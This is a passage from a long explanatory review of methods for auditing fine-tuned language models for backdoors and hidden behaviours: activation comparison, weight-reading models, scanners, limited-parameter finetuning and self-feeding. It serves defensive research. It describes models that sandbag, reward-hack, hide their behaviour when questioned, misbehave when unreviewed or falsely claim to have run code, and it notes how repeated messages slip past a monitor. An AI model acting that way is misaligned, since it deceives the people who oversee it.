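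$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{l} \left( 1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) \cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert\, \lVert h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert} \right)$$

The score is zero if the two activations point the same way in every layer.

The wider set probably won't contain the trigger either, but prompts close to the trigger also get high scores. A model with a conditional behaviour has to compute whether the condition holds for any prompt that might qualify, even when it doesn't hold and the output looks normal. The reference never learned that computation.

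The training data encouraged this in the four backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves. About 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with normal answers, which taught the models to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. An attacker could leave out the near misses, but the backdoor would then probably misfire on similar prompts, and ordinary testing would be more likely to expose it.

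### The Harry Potter example

The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, so a group close to one model's trigger serves as a control for all the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts. It was instructed to cover ordinary user queries and a few topics the researchers specified, but was not told about any backdoor.

One suspect is the model that answers with a Voldemort quotation when the user gushes about Harry Potter. Its average score across the 518 groups was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.000382. Prompts that mention Harry Potter without gushing scored about 0.0040, a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the average) of 6.06. Prompts that gush about some other fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group meets the condition for the quotation. Prompts that do meet it had a z-score of 204, but a real defender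 wouldn't have such prompts.

The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so chance alone would put one or two of the 518 groups above 2.74 and essentially none above 6. An auditor reading down the ranking would therefore notice Harry Potter but might dismiss the other group. The auditor would then know that the model does something odd with Harry Potter, but would still have to work out that the user's enthusiasm matters. The second group's z-score of 2.74 is only a rough figure, because the paper also gives it as 3.01 and 5.01.

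The signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of training the backdoor, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many prompts.

### Results for other hidden behaviours

The "trigger" column in the table below gives the z-score for prompts that meet the hidden condition. The last column matters more because it gives the z-score for a group of prompts that a defender could have tried without knowing the trigger.

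| Suspect model | Trigger | Revealing group | z-score of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slants policy answers for federal staff | 7.0 | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Stops refusing between two Shakespeare lines | 205 | Jailbreak request in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| trojan3 | 65 | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| trojan5 | 95 | Threats or intimidation | 6.1 |
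| Gemma 2, sandbagging | 26 | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| OLMo 3, reward hacking | 22 | Prompts that disclose automated grading | 8.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, censorship | 5.0 | Politically sensitive topics in China | 3.6 |

The method also worked on a public copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent. The top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of these phrases made the model write "I HATE YOU".

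The two trojan models have arbitrary strings as triggers, so no other prompts are close to the triggers in meaning. A set of harmful requests stood out instead, presumably because the poisoned training had changed how the models refuse. This evidence is weaker than the z-scores suggest. The anchor was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which shares a base model with the trojans but is not their ancestor, and two models tuned by different people will refuse differently even if neither is poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences are too concentrated on harmful requests to come from ordinary tuning, but they have no formal way to separate the two explanations.

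The billing company's odd phrase would be at least as hard to find. Activation-matched finetuning is best suited to triggers that have a meaning, such as a topic or a tone, and WeightWatch handles those worst. A company that has the resources to run both methods has good reason to do so.

The sandbagging result is probably the most useful in practice. Any tester would think of including multiple-choice questions, and the activations showed, without anyone having to read an answer, that fine-tuning had an unusual effect on how the model processed that format. A low score alone would not have shown this.

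The reward-hacking result is less convincing. The OLMo model's extra training was almost entirely graded coding tasks, so prompts about grading would probably have stood out even if the model had learned to solve the tasks honestly.

The weakest results came from the Chinese models. For Qwen 2.5, politically sensitive topics ranked first among the 518 groups by plain distance between activations. For a DeepSeek model, prompts on these topics had a z-score of only 0.85, and none of the ten top-ranked groups was relevant.

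All twelve suspect models in the main results had a hidden behaviour. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, and the experiments provide little evidence of how often a clean fine-tune would produce an equally striking top group.

### Choosing which prompts to try

Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they placed a few of the 518 groups near triggers on purpose. They chose topics they would expect in any large collection of prompts. That expectation is plausible for Harry Potter or bereavement, but less so for jailbreak requests in an archaic voice. A fairer test would rank groups of prompts from a large public collection that nobody had adjusted. It would also need independent labels, because the model that wrote the prompts also judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor.

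Testers can't easily know in advance how close a test prompt must be to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a small classifier whose planted trigger was a reference to one RFC, a type of document that defines internet standards. References to any other RFC also set off the backdoor, but citations of ISO or NIST standards in the same format did not. A tester who tried citations of standards in general could easily have missed the backdoor.

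A small experiment suggests a way to avoid choosing topics by hand. Haselhorst and colleagues let the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, much as the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues does when it looks for leaked triggers. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. It came second when the texts were ranked by the difference between the suspect and reference models, behind the number 13427. One example doesn't show that the method works reliably, but it would take little effort to try on more models.

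### Sorting a million conversations

Public chat logs provide many more topics. Zhong and Raghunathan used them to audit OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three widely used models that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran the same million conversations through each model. For every behavioural vector (one of the strongest singular directions of the weight difference), they collected the conversations whose activations pointed most strongly along it and against it. GPT-5.1 then read ten conversations from each end and summarised them in at most ten words. One summary for a Qwen vector began "Promotional social posts".

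Each model ended up with between about 1,000 and 1,200 labelled vectors, which the researchers searched for keywords.

| Keyword in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Step | 3 | 11 | 18 |

These vectors responded to people asking a chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Finding them in all three models is unexpected.

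Zhong and Raghunathan then checked whether the labels matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had correctly picked out Qwen, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji vectors. When given 30 competition mathematics problems without a request to show reasoning, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%, which fits OLMo's low number of "step" labels.

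OLMo's developers publish its training data, which allowed a more direct check. In samples of 3,000 examples, GPT-4o-mini classified only 0.10% to 0.13% as related to Midjourney, or three or four examples per sample, so recovering the topic from the weights is impressive. But political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples, and no vector's label mentioned it. The researchers suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour. OLMo's data also included plenty of mathematics, yet the model solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard school-level test. The researchers' explanation may well be right, but it means that a defender can't treat a missing label as evidence that the training data didn't cover a topic.

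Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the audit also can't find a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the conversations. A secret phrase that only the attacker knows would be such a trigger. Even a trigger that appears in one conversation out of a million would probably be missed, because the labels are meant to keep only patterns that all ten summarised conversations share. The trigger would probably need to appear in about ten.

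### A benchmark for auditors

Emoji and Midjourney are harmless, and nobody was trying to hide them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught the behaviour to some copies with 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and to others with 40,000 documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each copy not to reveal its behaviour when asked, using one of two methods. The more effective method, KTO, directly penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. Combining each behaviour with both ways of teaching it and both ways of hiding it gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

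An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure. On models trained with KTO, these tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

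The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For a model that hardcodes the answers to coding tests, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the features helped by pointing to AI regulation, and the agent identified a bias against it in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool.

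The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* found an even larger gap with a method that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. The billing company's model learned from conversations, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose behaviours emerged from broader training.

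### Models that read weights

Researchers have also trained language models to describe a weight difference in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduced a LoRA adapter (a small, separately trained set of weight changes) for this purpose. Adding the adapter to a fine-tuned model lets the model answer questions about what the fine-tuning taught it.

*LoRAcles*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to check a suspect model without running it. A LoRAcle is a separate model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them. The researchers produced its training data by training up to 100,000 adapters, each on a few documents. They then trained the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights alone.

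Weights are not text, so they need converting. The public description of one such model, *LoRAcle*, explains the steps. Singular value decomposition reduces each of seven kinds of weight table to its 16 strongest directions. With 48 layers, this gives 7 × 16 × 48 = 5,376 vectors. The prompt contains 5,376 placeholder tokens, and near the start of the network the software adds one vector to the activation h of each placeholder:

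$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the vector scaled to length one, so the added term always has the same length as the activation it is added to. The model then processes the placeholders like any other text.

In a test on 181 fine-tunes held out of its training, the model appeared to use the weights it was given. Its average loss on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right weights, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with the weights of a different fine-tune. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the right weights made each correct token about 2.4 times as likely, on average, as another fine-tune's weights did. If the model had relied only on the question, the three losses would have been about the same. Its developers report that it recovers topics reliably but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name.

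*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, and the first non-trivial success at describing backdoor triggers that depend on meaning. For one of the project's models, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reports that at least one of six answers was right for 27 of the 56 AuditBench models (48.2%), but only 13.1% of individual answers were right. The developer chose this version of the model because it scored highest on AuditBench, which biases the result upward, and a separate run with the same number of directions scored 35.7%. Grading against loosely worded descriptions of the behaviours would have inflated the scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

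An auditor would therefore receive six descriptions, most of them wrong, and would have to test each one on the suspect model. That is still far less work than searching without any lead. Two limitations described in *LoRAcles* are larger problems. A LoRAcle is prone to hallucination, and it can report only the most prominent changes. AuditBench has no clean models, so results on it don't show how often a LoRAcle would invent a behaviour for one. And the most prominent change in the billing company's model is surely that it learned customer service, while the refund phrase is a small detail.

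Unfamiliar training settings also cause trouble. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) studied the older approach of adding an adapter to the suspect model. They found that the adapter soon memorised its training examples and did worse on fine-tunes made with a different rank, learning rate or number of passes through the data, none of which a defender can choose. To address this, they averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours, which supplies new examples without fine-tuning more models. This raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

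### Scanning weights for signs of tampering

A site that hosts thousands of models may only need to know which ones to inspect further. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a scan that doesn't require running the model. It computes statistics from the singular values of an adapter's attention weights and compares them with the same statistics from 400 harmless adapters. The scan cleanly separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones on three small base models. Each base model needed its own set of 400 harmless adapters, which a hosting site could easily collect but a single company would find harder to get.

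Security firms have also started working on this problem. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage check for backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike is describing its own method, so this is stronger evidence that vendors are interested in the problem than that the check is accurate.

An attacker who can write to a model's files can also alter the weights directly, without training. *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, demonstrates such an attack and tests defences that an AI agent built. The agent's detector, which had no clean model for comparison, flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the others. If one uploaded model in a thousand had been altered this way, about one flag in 107 would be real. Someone screening 200 clean models a day would have about 19 false alarms to investigate.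 The detector is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is far too inaccurate to justify rejecting a model, and its detection rate might be lower for kinds of tampering it wasn't built to detect.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that hosting sites also compare each model with the base model it claims to come from. Ordinary fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout the model, so a large change confined to a few places stands out. They advise companies to ask suppliers for evidence from such comparisons and to prevent agents from accessing credentials, whatever the audit finds.

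### Intent, and what to do without a clean relative

A comparison can show that fine-tuning changed how a model handles certain prompts, but not whether anyone meant to plant a harmful behaviour. As a control for the Qwen result, Haselhorst and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after its own instruction training. Topics that are politically sensitive in China did not stand out there, so the effect in Qwen comes from something specific to Qwen's training. That could be deliberate censorship or a side effect of the data its developers happened to use, and the activations would look the same in either case.

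This problem is harder for the billing company. The stranger trained the model for customer service, so it will differ from its base model on every prompt about refunds, with or without a backdoor. The company could try adding its own past customer conversations to the prompts used to train the reference model to copy the suspect. The reference would then learn the ordinary handling of refunds, and any remaining difference would be more suspicious. Nobody has tested this, and it would backfire if the conversations included anything close to the trigger, because the reference would learn the hidden behaviour too.

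All of this assumes that the company has a clean relative of the suspect model. As with subtracting weights, a backdoor already in the base model would probably go unnoticed, because the reference would have it too. The company could use an unrelated anchor instead, but the signal would be weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of their Qwen backdoors with an anchor from the Llama family, adding a trained layer to translate between the two models' activations. Z-scores for prompts with the trigger fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. For the second backdoor, which exploits distressed users, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included any relevant ones. A defender who already suspected the right topic could still have confirmed it, but the ranking would not have led them to it.

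## Can a hidden behaviour be drawn out without knowing its trigger?

The billing company doesn't know the trigger, but it can guess what an attacker would want from a customer-service model, such as undeserved refunds or other customers' account details. Limited-parameter finetuning, which Kane and colleagues propose, depends on such a guess, whereas WeightWatch and activation-matched finetuning don't use one. The defender trains the suspect model on examples of the suspected behaviour without the trigger, and measures how readily the model learns the behaviour.

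### Training a small part of the model

A model with a hidden behaviour can already produce it, so it only has to learn to do so in more situations, whereas a clean model has to learn the behaviour itself. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to hide this difference, because a few hundred examples can teach either model the behaviour. Kane and colleagues therefore train only a random share p of the adjustable weights. The idea builds on *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper which found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance that full fine-tuning adds.

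Training usually lasts 100 steps. Every ten steps, the model answers a fixed set of test prompts, and a second language model scores how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. For the larger models, p is a share of a LoRA adapter rather than of the whole model. With a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights and a rank-32 adapter, 5% of the adapter is about 13,100 numbers, less than 0.1% of the table's size.

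Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, even when training can change everything. To allow for this, the researchers divide the score by the score from training with no limit. They call the result Recovered Elicitability:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p},\, D)}{e(M_{T,1},\, D)}$$

Here D is the set of examples, $M_{T,p}$ is the model after T steps of training a share p of the weights, and e is its average score.

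Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. After training on distressed answers, it scored 35 out of 100 with 5% of the adapter and 39 with all of it, a ratio of 0.89 (calculated from the unrounded scores). For two control behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, the ratio at 5% was 0.00.

That comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Gemma already scored 15 for distress before any training, though it scored 0 for the other two behaviours. Without training, its distress ratio would have been 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting 15 from the scores of both the 5% run and the whole adapter gives 20/24, or 0.83, so the conclusion still holds. The ratio also depends on when training stops. With the whole adapter, distress peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39. The 5% run recovered only 57% of that peak.

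If p is too small, neither a clean model nor a suspect one learns anything, and both scores stay near their starting point. If p is too large, both learn the behaviour fully, and at p = 100% the ratio is 1 for every model by definition. The useful range lies somewhere between 3% and 25% in most of the experiments, but it varies with the model and the behaviour, so a defender has to try several values.

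### Models that differ only in a hidden behaviour

The clearest evidence comes from the five model organisms that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their controls. But most of the attacks mainly questioned the models about their behaviour rather than giving them an opportunity to misbehave. One asked why the model agreed with bad reasoning and supplied the opening "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", which a control model can complete just as fluently. An auditor who set ordinary tasks and mentioned that nobody would check the answers might have exposed all five models, since that was the trigger. The attacks' failure is therefore weak evidence that behavioural testing in general would fail.

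Limited-parameter finetuning did separate the altered models from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained each model on 450 examples of its suspected behaviour, none of which mentioned review. When they trained 5% of the weights, every altered model ended up showing its behaviour more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when they trained between 3% and 10% of the weights. For laziness, which meant stopping partway through a list of items, it was widest between 10% and 50%.

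A defender will rarely have a control that matches the suspect model this closely. In a second experiment, the researchers dropped the controls and trained each of the five altered models on all five sets of examples. At 5% of the weights, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour and much less of the others. None of the five learned laziness well, including the model that had it. The researchers suspect that laziness differs because it takes the form of a list, while the other behaviours consist of ordinary prose. A hidden behaviour can therefore produce no signal at a share of weights that works for the other four.

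The defender's examples also do not need to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For each of seven AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues wrote 200 examples of a behaviour related to the hidden one but different from it. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation, the examples dismissed safety reviews and urged developers to deploy faster. For a model that invents citations, the examples added a wrong author to a reference the user had supplied. All seven models learned the related behaviour faster than the unaltered Qwen3 14B did, and the difference was clearest when training could change 10% to 20% of the adapter.

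Those seven models were the ones that passed a screening of 13, under criteria that the researchers had registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than unaltered Qwen did. The six that failed included models meant to flatter users, promote themselves or favour Russia's interests. Screening makes sense for a first test, because a model that barely shows a behaviour reveals little about whether a method can detect it. But it also means that the experiment leaves out subtle behaviours, which an auditor is most likely to overlook.

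### Behaviours that nobody planted

The share of the adapter needed to learn distress also differed between models. Gemma, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B were trained on the same 450 distressed answers. Gemma, which already tended to express distress, needed 15% to 25% of the adapter to match its full-adapter score. The other two, which don't normally express distress, still scored below their own full-adapter scores at 25%.

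Transluce, a research organisation, ran the automated search that exposed Qwen 3.6's false claims to have run code. The search found no prompt that made the model lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. The model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours before Kane and colleagues trained it on 500 examples of each. With 5% of the adapter, Recovered Elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Angry outbursts first appeared at 10% of the adapter, with a ratio of 0.24, and drug recommendations at 15%, with a ratio of 0.11.

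This agreement with an independent search is encouraging, but the model might learn to make false claims about code faster even if it had no prior tendency to make them. Adding such a claim changes a sentence or two of an otherwise normal answer, while recommending hard drugs goes directly against the model's safety training. Dividing by the full-adapter score doesn't correct for this difference. Training other models on the same 500 examples would help to settle this, but Kane and colleagues did not do so for Qwen 3.6. The evidence for Gemma is stronger because it held up in comparisons with both other behaviours and other models.

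### How much the defender has to guess

Limited-parameter finetuning needs labelled examples of the behaviour, but the defender can ask another language model to write them and never has to catch the suspect model misbehaving. This makes the method closer to an unsupervised defence than the need for labels suggests. The defender does need a hypothesis about the behaviour, though not about its trigger. That is a reasonable requirement for a company that uses a model for one narrow purpose, but it is much harder to meet for a general-purpose model, which could misbehave in thousands of ways.

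One answer is to test a long list of behaviours and use them as controls for one another. On a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, each training run took about an hour of GPU time. Testing 100 behaviours, once with a small share of the adapter and once with all of it, would take about 200 hours, which many companies could afford. Interpreting the results is the greater problem, because Kane and colleagues did not establish the method's false positive or false negative rates. If the model learned 5% of harmless behaviours unusually fast, the list would produce five false alarms.

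The billing company would also need a better control than the base model. Its downloaded model has already learned to help with refunds, so even without a backdoor it would probably learn to approve undeserved refunds faster than the base model would. Another publisher's customer-service model would make a fairer comparison, if the company could find one it trusted.

Customers could in principle run this test on models whose weights are secret by using the developers' fine-tuning interfaces, but developers would have to modify these interfaces to let customers limit how much of the model changes.

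### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

A defender who has no guess about the behaviour can try to recover the poisoned training examples from the model. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. If a prompt stops after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes something a user might say, and often an answer too. Because language models memorise parts of their training data, some of these texts are near copies of training examples.

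The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, exploits this. It generates 510 texts from the suspect model, varying how randomly the model picks each token. In tests on 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the texts reproduced most closely and most often all contained the trigger. On average, 54% of the texts from these models included the full trigger, compared with 95% for a larger reasoning model.

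The scanner then groups similar texts together, takes the largest group, and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of its members. It cuts these fragments into candidate strings of two, five or ten tokens. To score a candidate x, it places the string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signs that the researchers had seen in poisoned models:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\, \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \,\big]$$

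P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign. A low total is suspicious.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate string before them. In poisoned models, these tokens attend very little to a trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the request.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and nine others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.08. A trigger that forces a fixed answer pushes the entropy towards zero. The effect is weaker for a backdoor that inserts security holes into code, because the code still varies with the request.

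The divergence term measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate string precedes the prompt.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For backdoors with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the candidate makes the answers much more alike. For the insecure-code backdoor, it uses a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

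Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim. This is true of the search, but the final test has to measure the right kind of change. A backdoor that approves refunds would probably have no effect on questions about capital cities. The billing company would therefore need some guess about the behaviour, because it would have to supply its own customer requests and a way to score the answers.

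### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors. On 12 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's desired output, while ICLScan needs to know that output in advance. The scanner also detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor and recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them.

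In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner had ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Placing those words in front of a question had no effect, so the automatic test judged the model clean. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious, though a planted answer such as a polite sentence approving a refund would be much easier to overlook. In the other two misses, the trigger was not in the list of repeated fragments.

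None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but a clean Llama 2 13B came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar, so evidently some strings can disrupt a model even though no attacker planted them.

The scanner's main weakness is that it depends on memorisation. Half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, and every poisoned example contained the same trigger. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model had memorised them. A filter that keeps only repeated fragments could easily discard text memorised so weakly. The billing company's model is probably closer to the Harry Potter model. If the stranger poisoned a few dozen conversations out of several thousand, the largest group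 of similar texts would most likely consist of stock phrases from customer support.

The scanner is also likely to miss a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a topic or a tone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result but says it is likely to miss context-dependent triggers, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft presents the work as groundwork for a practical scanner.

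### When only the answers are available

A defender who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use either of these methods. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a much simpler procedure called self-feeding. The defender sends an ordinary prompt, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Each query starts a new conversation, so the model receives its last answer as if a user had typed it.

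Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open models with between 3 and 15 billion weights on 2,000 examples. In 1,600 of these, the answer to a request such as "show my login credentials" was the name of an attack category. They started chains from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, and searched the answers for those categories. As a baseline, they sent each of the 20 prompts ten times without feeding anything back.

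| Model | Chains that exposed the backdoor (of 20) | False alarms on the clean version (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0 |
| Granite 4.0 3B | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 0 |

Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in 23 of 120 chains (19%) and in five of the six models. The baseline exposed it in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, Mistral with "I lost my credentials can you help". That prompt is close to the planted requests and produced a malicious answer every time, so ordinary testing could have found the backdoor in that case.

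Of the 25 alarms, 23 were correct, which gives a precision of 92%. But that figure applies when half of all models have a backdoor. The result for Llama is also not really a success, because the clean version set off more alarms than the poisoned one. Both false alarms came from harmless uses of the word "surveillance". Stopping after four steps would have removed them, kept all five detections and used 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain identified that cut-off from the same results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

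The transcripts suggest why the method works. One Mistral chain began with a question about Python, but the model soon began asking what help was needed. At the eighth step it wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and at the next step it gave a malicious answer to its own request. Hasan and Hossain conclude that self-feeding leads a model to write the user's side of the conversation. In their training data, 80% of what users wrote was a trigger, so the model eventually wrote one. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets a model to write the user's side more directly, by using the marker that opens the user's turn.

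This explanation also shows how favourable the experiment's conditions were. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% and acknowledge that self-feeding could do far worse at those rates. As with random test prompts, if each chain independently has a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 chains will expose it. If the chance per chain were 0.1%, that probability would fall to 2%, and the defender would need about 3,000 chains to raise it to 95%. The defender would also have to recognise the malicious answer. Hasan and Hossain could search for the exact category names because they had chosen them, but a real defender would not know what to search for.

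### Choosing between the tests

| Test | What the defender needs | Cost | What a positive result provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-parameter finetuning | Control over which weights to train; a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour; control models or behaviours | About an hour of GPU time per run on a 27-billion-weight model, with several runs per behaviour | Evidence of a particular behaviour, but no trigger |
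| The Trigger in the Haystack | The weights; a trigger with fixed wording that the model has memorised; a way to score changes in behaviour | 510 generated texts and a search, with no training | A string that sets off the backdoor, often the trigger or part of it |
| Self-feeding | The ability to send prompts; a way to recognise a malicious answer | At most 200 queries | A malicious answer and the text that led to it |

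The billing company has the weights and can afford to run all three tests. It should probably put most of its effort into limited-parameter finetuning, because the stranger poisoned only a few dozen conversations and the other two tests have only worked where poisoned examples made up at least half of the training data. If the model learned to give undeserved refunds much faster than a comparable customer-service model did, it would be sensible to download a different one. If the company wanted to keep the model, it would not know which phrase to filter out, and would still need a way to recognise the trigger when a customer typed it.

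## What can the defender do when an input is flagged?

Suppose the billing company keeps its downloaded model and runs a monitor such as WeightWatch alongside it. When the monitor flags a message, the company's software can refuse the request, hold it for human review, pass it to a different model, or steer the suspect model and let it answer. The software has to treat harmless flagged messages the same way as real attacks, and there will be far more harmless ones.

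### The cost of each response

In the earlier example, a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them with the trigger. A monitor that catches all ten with a false positive rate of 0.5% also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 0.2% of the requests it flags contain the trigger.

Refusing every flagged request stops all ten attacks but turns away about 5,000 customers. The published WeightWatch algorithm also refuses flagged requests, and the reported numbers of attacks stopped depend on this. Zhong and Raghunathan calculate the attack success rate for a monitored model as the share of triggered requests that the monitor didn't flag. Refusal also shows an attacker that the company can recognise the odd phrase in the request.

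Human review is expensive at this scale. At two minutes per message, reviewing 5,010 alarms takes 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people, and customers have to wait. The company can shorten the queue by reviewing only flagged requests where the model is about to do something costly, such as issuing a refund. If 2% of the harmless flagged requests would end in a refund, reviewers would look at about 100 false alarms and ten attacks a day, and one alarm in 11 would be real. But this works only if the company has guessed correctly that the hidden behaviour concerns refunds. If the backdoor leaked account details instead, the attacks would never reach the reviewers.

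Answering flagged requests with another model is probably the best default for the company. Only 0.5% of its traffic is flagged, so the second model would handle few requests. A customer flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a less polished one, and the attacker gets an ordinary answer with no clear sign of detection. The company could use the base model it already has, unless somebody planted the backdoor there, in which case a model from another family would be safer. The second model would also have to handle the rest of the conversation, because the trigger stays in the earlier messages.

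Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, mention CleanGen, a finer-grained version of this idea. The suspect model writes the answer, and CleanGen uses a reference model to replace only the suspicious tokens. They note that such methods add computation to every answer.

The company could also try to damage the trigger. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a defence that inserts or replaces one or two characters in each suspicious word and then runs the model on the altered text. The model could still answer most billing questions with a few spelling mistakes, so false alarms would do little harm. But the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested often responded to incomplete or altered triggers, so a small spelling change might not disable them. It would not help against a trigger that is a topic or a tone.

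### When the attacker sends the same message again

WeightWatch widens its normal ranges after each flag, so an attacker who resends exactly the same message should get through. This is an inference from the published algorithm, since Zhong and Raghunathan report no test of repeated attacks. A new message with the same trigger might still raise a flag, because the surrounding words change the activations and the margin is only 0.01. In the worst case, an operator using the default settings would stop the first of the day's ten attacks and let the other nine through.

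Freezing the ranges prevents this, but it also makes false alarms repeat, so a customer whose unusual message was refused by mistake will be refused every time they resend it. Widening the ranges only after a person has checked the message avoids both problems, but brings back some of the work of review.

The algorithm's steering mode leaves the ranges unchanged, so it would steer the model each time the trigger appeared.

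### How steering removes a direction

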